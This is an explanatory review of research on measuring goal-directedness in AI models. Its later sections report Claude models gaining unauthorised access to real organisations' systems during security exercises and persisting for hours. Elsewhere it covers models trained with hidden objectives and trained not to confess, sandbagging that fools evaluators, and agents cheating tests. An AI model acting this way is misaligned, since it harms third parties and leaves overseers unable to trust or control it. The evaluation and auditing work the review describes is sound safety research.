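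Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close. Even the top two seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though the gap could be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their goal-directedness scores.

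Models often fell short because they took too few measurements. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. A single reading is unreliable. If two blocks are 9 and 8.5 cm high, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order 34% of the time, while averaging nine readings of each lowers this to 11%. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower.

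The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to manage the whole task, so the longer context of the larger tasks does not fully explain their shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well below the attainable level.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait, although all the tasks used the same environment. The ranking is of little use now, because these models are several generations old and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often fabricated the environment's responses.

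The score measures only how well a model pursues an instructed goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. A score of 0.625 could therefore mean that the model pursues the user's goal weakly, or that it also strongly pursues another goal.

The method also depends on models trying harder on the separate parts of a task than on the whole task. Suppose the model that could attain 10 is just as careless when the researchers test its abilities one by one. They might then estimate that it can attain only 7, and its score would rise from 0.625 to 1. A model that underperformed deliberately and consistently would look fully goal-directed, so an evaluator who suspects this needs another estimate of its ability.

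### Looking inside a navigating agent

An agent that walks into a dead end may have stopped pursuing its goal, or it may be mistaken about the maze's layout. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by examining a network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They put gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in square grids with walls, showed it the whole grid, and had it move one step at a time towards a goal square. They then compared its moves with an optimal policy.

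The model made more mistakes as the grids became larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An object that resembles a goal can therefore influence a model even when it is irrelevant to the instructed goal.

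To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct each cell from the model's activity just before it started to reason. The reconstructions were about 70% accurate, usually placing the model and the goal roughly correctly but missing many walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed map, which the researchers take as evidence that many failures came from the model's inaccurate map of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

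This evidence is weakened by the fact that two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, so a mistaken move can easily match an inaccurate map by chance. Fewer of the model's moves were also optimal on the reconstructed maps than on the real grid, where about 87% were. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single cell. When they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, more moves were optimal on the maps than on the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

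The model's activity also contained information about its upcoming moves. A second decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activity after reasoning and 41.5% of the time from activity before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. From the activity before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to have had a rough plan before it wrote any reasoning.

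A representationalist would also want to know whether the maps cause the moves. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions they had used for decoding, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain other positions. So a decoder can read the maps, but it is unclear whether the model uses them in that form. The experiment on Gemma came closer to finding a represented objective, because adding a preference direction changed the model's choices between tasks.

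### Audits with a known answer

These measures are hard to check, because nobody knows what a commercial model's true goal is, if it has one. Researchers can address this by training a known goal into a model and asking others to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a 2025 case in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models and to keep this objective secret. Teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools (methods for studying a network's internal activity) and analysis of its training data.

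Several teams identified both the objective and the biases it exploited, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data. The one team without access to that data failed. This is discouraging for outside evaluators, who rarely see a commercial model's training data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used the same idea on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

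| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, with prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |
| The target's predictions of what the user will say next, with prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| The ability to write the start of the target's replies, with help from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
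| Changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools helped only when a second AI model used them to try many different prompts. When the investigator used them by itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%. This suggests that trying a wide variety of situations helps an audit more than asking in a clever way. Two of the three tools avoid having the target reply as the Assistant, the character that the researchers trained to keep the secret.

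Tools for examining or changing the target's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of secrecy training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and received the same secrecy training. The best tool overall also found most of the behaviours learned from documents but far fewer of those learned from conversations. A method that works on planted goals may therefore fail on goals that arise in ordinary training, because the two kinds of goals may leave different traces in the model.

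Many of the behaviours in AuditBench are also more like habits than goals. The investigator could detect flattery, for example, by reading a few ordinary answers, without working out what the model was trying to achieve. The 2025 audit was harder in this respect because the teams had to find a common aim behind a set of odd behaviours.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its first reason is that we can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it had to wait until tomorrow. We can always add another condition to the description, and there is no objective point at which to stop.

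A second reason is that MacDermott and colleagues' measure treats everything around the agent as an environment that doesn't reason about the agent in return. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff, and the other has to guess whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each then has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

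Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent doesn't solve the problem. Two networks can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may not work on another. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse that knows only that it is looking for something yellow may still be looking for cheese.

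The experiment does not fully support the argument, because it used the raw weights of small artificial networks, while most work on language models examines the activity of a single network as it processes different inputs. The probe for Gemma's preferences and the reconstructed maps both did better than chance on examples outside their training data.

The philosophical argument is stronger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it, not a property of the system alone. This is true of MacDermott and colleagues' measure, because the mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 or 0 depending on which outcome we choose.

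A measure can be relative and still make predictions that turn out right or wrong. Suppose we fit β to the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, and then put the mouse in a new maze without changing β. If it now finds the cheese only half the time, the average log probability of its choices is 0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2 = −0.92, which is 0.22 worse than guessing. The original score can never fall below zero, because we choose β after seeing the choices and can always set it to 0. If we fix the goal and β beforehand, the prediction can do worse than guessing, and then we should drop the description or limit it to the first maze.

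The same test helps us decide how detailed a description of a goal should be. "Wants cheese" and "wants cheese now" predict different behavior when a mouse has to wait for its cheese, so we can distinguish them by making it wait. If two descriptions make the same predictions in every situation that matters to us, we don't need to choose between them. The difficult case is again a pair of objectives that predict the same behavior in all our tests but different behavior in deployment.

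The reply is less convincing for groups of agents. An evaluator can give a model a partner that follows a fixed rule, as Abels and colleagues did in their games, so that the partner counts as part of the environment. But this test doesn't show what the model will do with a partner that adapts to it. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulations of many interacting agents, and they accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings.

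Experiments can help show how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its goals. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) analysed more than 1.5 million action sequences from language-model agents with 36 different profiles. Classifiers identified what an agent was pursuing 98% to 100% of the time, but identified its belief system, which governs how it interprets its objective, at most 34% of the time. An evaluator who watches a coding agent may therefore have good evidence that it is trying to finish the task, but much weaker evidence about whether it would stop if finishing the task harmed the user.

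## Do models' failures look like pursuit of a wrong goal?

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a model that competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Such a model's failures should consistently advance that goal. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) raised the possibility that a model might instead fail because it pursues no consistent goal. He noted that people, though intelligent, still behave in inconsistent and self-undermining ways.

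In his small survey, some participants ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence. Others ranked the same 60 by how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on the second list. These rankings reflect people's impressions, but later work measured models' errors directly.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

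Suppose two models answer the same ten questions many times, and both are right 70% of the time. Model A always fails the same three questions, while model B fails every question 30% of the time. We score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the target is always 1. If a model passes a question with probability *p*, its average squared error on that question is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

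The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the model's average result is from the target. The second is the variance, which measures how much its results differ between runs. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error.

| Average per question | Squared error | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
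| Model B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.7 |

On pass/fail tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a model passes when we pick one of its failures at random and run the same question again. This chance is zero for model A and 70% for model B. An evaluator can therefore estimate error-incoherence by rerunning each failure once.

For a single question, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A failure that happens once in 100 runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, whatever causes it.

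### Longer tasks, less consistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured error-incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repair, and questions on topics such as self-preservation. They collected at least 30 samples per question and, for the knowledge questions, also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They got similar results with several versions of the bias–variance split, including the squared-error version above for software tests.

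The main finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample when asked a question about being disconnected.

A model can make more mistakes on harder tasks without its error-incoherence rising. If model B failed every question 60% of the time instead of 30%, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

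To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but errors were much less consistent in the longer attempts. This does not establish that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument may support only one plausible answer while longer arguments can support several, so the pattern may partly reflect the questions.

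Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were, if anything, less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted how inconsistent the errors were better than model size did.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, the networks always chose the most probable token, so the variance came from different starting points and not from repeated runs.

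Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, made errors more consistent. With o4-mini on science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For model B, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and leave the squared bias at 0.09, so error-incoherence would fall to 0.19. Ensembling is harder for an agent, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be repeated and averaged.

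### Does inconsistency rule out a stable goal?

Hägele and colleagues suggest that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably not reflect the pursuit of any stable goal. Their results don't establish this, because they measure bias relative to the intended answer, not to any goal the model might have. Model A's three consistent failures could come from missing knowledge, and a model can also serve a consistent goal by failing in inconsistent ways.

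Suppose a coding agent cheats in every run, using each of four methods equally often to make the tests pass. If an evaluator scores each method separately, each appears in 25% of runs and has an error-incoherence of 0.75. If the evaluator scores the same runs only on whether the agent cheated, the error-incoherence is 0, because it cheated in all of them.

A harmful aim can also appear in only a few runs. If a model adopts a malicious persona in one run out of 100 and competently pursues that persona's aims throughout the run, nearly all of the error counts as variance. Error-incoherence compares separate runs, so it does not show whether the actions within a run are consistent with each other.

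The forum writer RobertM made related criticisms in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. RobertM argued that a very capable model that rarely fails could have high error-incoherence, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would have none. RobertM also objected that the smallest imitation optimisers were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is no evidence about how a capable model with a wrong goal would fail. A schemer might also behave well whenever researchers were measuring it.

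A commenter on the critique added that the best strategy is sometimes random, as in rock–paper–scissors against a skilled opponent. Another defended the study, arguing that a model with strong general abilities and a wrong goal would usually fail in consistent ways. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence against such a goal, though the commenter called the evidence extremely weak. The argument seems right for tests in which a wrong goal would favour one particular answer, but on most science questions it would not.

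Researchers also disagreed about what to expect before seeing any data. Hägele and colleagues argue that only a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by some rule) optimise a fixed objective. The critique replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training reliably produces those. What to expect therefore depends on which systems training favours, and we can't infer that from how rare a kind of system is among all possible ones.

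One of the researchers responded to the critique by saying that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They kept the finding about longer tasks, which they consider their most robust.

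Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that training can produce consistent failures if the reward is wrong. They split bias into two parts: the model's departure from its training objective, and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. If models keep improving at what developers train them to do, only the second part will remain. The researchers believe their tasks involved little of this second part, so their results provide little evidence about how consistently a model would exploit a faulty reward.

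### Persisting with the assigned task

Failures in real systems provide a different kind of evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, added a fourth incident. Each model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information in a fictional exercise.

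The models kept working on the assigned exercise for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run and took harmful actions along the way. Anthropic found no evidence that they had goals beyond that task, and no attempts to hide what they had done. The instructed goal is enough to explain the direction of their actions, but not why they went so far in pursuing it.

To investigate this, Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with changes to what the models had seen.

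| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of replays |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | About 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A forceful message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
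| Claude Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |

Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether it had permission than on whether the company was real. The Mythos 5 result is hard to reconcile with a fixed utility function over outcomes, because the reminder gave the same information in both cases. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue.

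The models also did not always persist in seeking the hidden information. An internal research model lost access to its target partway through the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the exercise with an added option to end an impossible task without penalty, the model took that option within four turns of losing access in every replay. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work.

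Attributing a goal also requires knowing what a model believed. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during its run, one at a time, and they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew this conclusion in its reasoning at only about 1% of its actions.

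A model that would never knowingly harm a real company but misreads the evidence could behave just like a model that doesn't care. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between an agent's reward and its planner. Unambiguous evidence helps tell the two models apart. When a system message plainly stated that the connection led to the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. It therefore gave some weight to whether its targets were real. Weaker evidence made it more likely to write that they might be real, but did not significantly change what it did.

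### How many runs does an evaluation need?

A single run can give the wrong impression of a model. In one run, the internal research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

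A model can complete many runs without failing and still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails with probability *q*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after *n* runs without a failure.

| Runs with no failure | Failure rate that remains plausible |
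|---|---|
| 30 | up to about 10% |
| 300 | up to about 1% |
| 3,000 | up to about 0.1% |

A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 30 runs. In a million uses, it would occur about 10,000 times. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples per question gave stable estimates of bias and variance averaged over a whole benchmark, but not necessarily for individual questions. An evaluator looking for a rare failure on one question needs many more samples.

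These limits apply only to situations like those in the test. Suppose a model always fails in 5% of contexts and never in the others. Running one randomly chosen context 300 times has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, while running 60 different contexts once each has a 95% chance. Evaluators could start with many contexts, then check whether each failure recurs by rerunning its context. Anthropic had found no warning of misconduct this severe in its pre-release tests. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

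After the incidents, Anthropic built such exercises and ran them 150 times per model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. In every harmful run, the model had also expressed the correct belief that the situation was in some way fake.

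If we treat the runs as repeats of one test, error-incoherence is 0.18 for Mythos 5, 0.69 for Opus 5 and 0.67 for Mythos 5.1. The newer models' failures look less systematic by this measure only because they are rarer. An evaluator can use error-incoherence to judge whether to expect the same failure again, but needs a different test to find out what the failures have in common.

One such test is to name a possible goal in advance and check whether varied failures serve it. Suppose a coding agent introduces a different bug into a payment system in each of 20 runs, and 18 of the bugs favour the same supplier. The code would vary from run to run, but if each bug were equally likely to help or harm the supplier, at least 18 would favour it in only about 1 in 5,000 sets of 20 runs. Evaluators could then change which supplier benefits from honest work, much as the grader-belief test changes what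 a model thinks its grader rewards. If the bugs still favoured the same supplier even when this made the agent fail its assigned task, the instructed goal would not be enough to explain them.
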